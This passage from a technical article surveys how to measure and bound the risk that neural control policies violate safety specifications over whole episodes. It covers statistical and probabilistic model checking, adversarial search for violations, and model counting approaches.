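|---|---|
| Never more than one per episode | 10% |
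| Independently | 9.5% |
| In runs of 10 steps | 1% |
| In runs of 100 steps | 0.1% |
| At every step of a bad episode | 0.01% |

If p is the per-step violation rate in operation and an episode has T steps, the chance that an episode contains a violation lies between p and Tp. It can't exceed the average number of violations per episode, which is Tp. It is at least p because no episode can contain more than T violations.

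Even a perfect estimate of p can therefore leave the risk per episode uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Clustering can also reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy with a per-step violation rate of 10⁻³, whose violations come in runs of 100 steps, has violations in 1% of its episodes, while one with a rate of 10⁻⁴ and independent violations has them in 9.5%. The upper limit is still useful when p is tiny, because if p is at most 10⁻⁹, then at most one episode in a million contains a violation, however the violations cluster.

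A specification for single steps may also miss what makes an episode dangerous. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up. One bad decision may also be enough. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, a policy can match the expert's choice in every state but one and still play badly if that one mistake leads into a hole (*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, 2023).

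### When someone is looking for the violation

A low violation rate means that violations will be rare in use only if nobody is trying to cause one. An attacker who can test a million inputs per second on a copy of the policy would find a one-in-a-billion violation by random guessing in about 17 minutes on average. At a rate of 2⁻⁶⁰, guessing would take about 36,500 years, but an attacker who has the weights can search for a violation with a SAT solver instead. ApproxMC lists some violating inputs while it counts, so anyone who can use it to count a network's violations can also find examples.

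An attacker may not need to tamper with the inputs of a policy that acts over time. The pilot of an intruding aircraft could fly in a way that creates an encounter the policy handles badly. The violation rate would then have been measured under a different distribution of encounters from the one the attacker chose.

The usual reply is that many disturbances a policy faces, such as wind and sensor noise, aren't chosen by an attacker, so the probability of a violation is the right measure for them. The same reasoning applies to randomized smoothing, where the defender adds random noise after the attacker picks the image. But the share of noisy copies that are misclassified has to be low around every image the attacker might pick, and a low average over typical images doesn't show this. A violation rate can also help compare two versions of a policy under random disturbances, though it doesn't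 show that either is safe against a determined attacker.

### Simulating whole episodes

The direct way to measure the risk per episode is to run episodes and count those that violate the specification. Statistical model checking does this for precisely stated properties, often written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot reaches its goal within 200 steps and never enters the red zone". *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Gros and colleagues apply it to neural policies. The policy picks each action, an executable model of the environment produces the next state, and the checker tests whether the resulting path satisfies the property.

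Sampling whole episodes gives the usual guarantees of random sampling, with each episode counting as one draw. A margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence therefore again takes 26,500 episodes, however long they are. States appear in the sample as often as the policy reaches them, and clustering needs no separate treatment. All this holds for the simulated environment, which may differ from the real one.

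Measuring rare failures takes as many samples as before. If one episode in a million goes wrong, the 18/p rule requires 18 million episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode and a million steps per second, that takes five hours, and many simulators are much slower than a small network.

Recent studies often use far fewer episodes. *ROVER* (2025) checks 100 recorded runs of a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart. If all 100 satisfy a rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a similar test for learned controllers. The test draws random starting states, counts the unsafe trajectories and bounds the violation rate with a stated confidence. The paper adds that such a bound may not cover the worst case.

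Sampling also has a limit that more episodes can't remove. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that, in general, samples alone can't certify that a policy reaches its goal with probability one in an unknown environment. Certification becomes possible if we know a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Without one, the environment could always contain a trap too unlikely to show up in the samples.

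### Bounding every episode

Probabilistic model checking calculates the risk instead of estimating it from samples. If there are few enough states, a tool can build the complete Markov chain, which lists every state the policy can reach and the probability of each move between them. The chance of a failure within k steps is then the average chance of a failure within k − 1 steps from each possible next state, weighted by the probability of moving to that state.

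*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) reports an 84% chance of a collision within 100 steps in an obstacle-avoidance task. The chain had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and the analysis took 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. Such results are exact for the model, even when failures are rare, but the chain for a policy with 60 binary inputs could have 10¹⁸ states.

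*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles continuous states by grouping similar ones into polytopes. The policies it studies choose actions at random, with probabilities set by a neural network. For each group, an optimization solver finds the lowest and highest probability of each action, and the method splits groups where the range is too wide. It then finds which groups each action can lead to and calculates the highest possible chance of failure.

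For example, suppose the policy accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 in one group of states. Accelerating leads to a second group, where the policy accelerates with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and accelerating there causes a crash. If this is the only way to crash, the chance of a crash is at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The true chance may be lower, because there may be no trajectory with the highest probability at both steps. The gap between the bound and the true chance grows with every step.

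The bound is certain and holds for every starting state in the chosen region, so it also covers an attacker who picks the start. But it is hard to compute. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and the time limit was three hours:

| Task | Steps | Upper bound on the chance of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, larger starting region | 20 | 0% to 63% | 30 to 111 minutes |
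| Cruise control | 7 | 3.1% to 62% | 29 to 176 minutes |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 5.7% | 69 to 71 minutes |

The ranges come from different ways of grouping the states. Bacci and Parker note that the horizons were typically the longest they could check. At twenty steps a second, seven steps would be about a third of a second of driving.

More recent work has not removed this limit. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), methods that enclose all reachable states work only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, and directly verifying motion planners with millions is intractable. The paper instead uses a small, verified controller to follow the path that the large planner proposes. Marzari and colleagues (2026) report that verification over several steps still has no standard benchmarks. They list rare events over long horizons as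 an open problem because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies the approach to sequence models by treating their step-by-step output as a Markov chain.

### Counting over whole episodes

In principle, a counter could also measure the risk per episode. The formula would contain one copy of the policy and one of the environment for each step, and its solutions would be the combinations of starting state and random events that lead to a failure. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a neural policy, but several of the parts needed for one already exist.

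*Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) applies weighted counting to Markov chains without a neural network. Its tool, Rubicon, gives each random choice at each step a true/false variable, weighted by the choice's probability. In one example, three paths reach the target within three steps, with probabilities of 12%, 20% and 10%, so the weighted count is 42%. Rubicon computes this sum exactly with a binary decision diagram. With a suitable order of variables, the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the number of steps, but this upper bound is also proportional to the number of states and exponential in the number of random choices per step.

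Vazquez-Chanlatte (2019), in *A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems*, translates questions about Markov chains into unweighted counts, which approximate counters can handle. Little work has connected Markov chain analysis with model counting since. Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, translate Markov chains without cycles into weighted counting problems and back, and describe the formal relationship between the two as largely unexplored. *Planning with Learned Binarized Neural Networks Benchmarks for MaxSAT Evaluation 2021* (2021) encodes planning problems that involve binarized networks, with constraints repeated for every time step, but its solver looks for the best plan and doesn't count solutions.

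The obvious obstacle to encoding a whole episode in one formula is size. With a policy as large as those in the largest NPAQ formulas, a 1,000-step episode would need 3.5 billion variables and 6.2 billion clauses, before adding the environment.

The number of variables to count over depends on the source of the randomness. If only the starting state is random, the number stays the same however long the episode is. If the environment adds eight random bits at every step, 1,000 steps add 8,000 variables, about ten times as many as in the configuration formulas that ApproxMC could barely handle. Short episodes in a deterministic environment would therefore be the best place to start.

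Longer episodes make sampling slower too. At ten million forward passes per second, a sampler can run 864 million episodes of 1,000 steps in a day. By the 18/p rule, that is enough to measure failure rates above about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per episode, compared with 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for single decisions. A counter that finished within a day would therefore become worthwhile at failure rates a thousand times higher than for single decisions. But its solver would have to trace each failure back through a thousand copies of the network, and no experiments so far suggest that a solver could do this.
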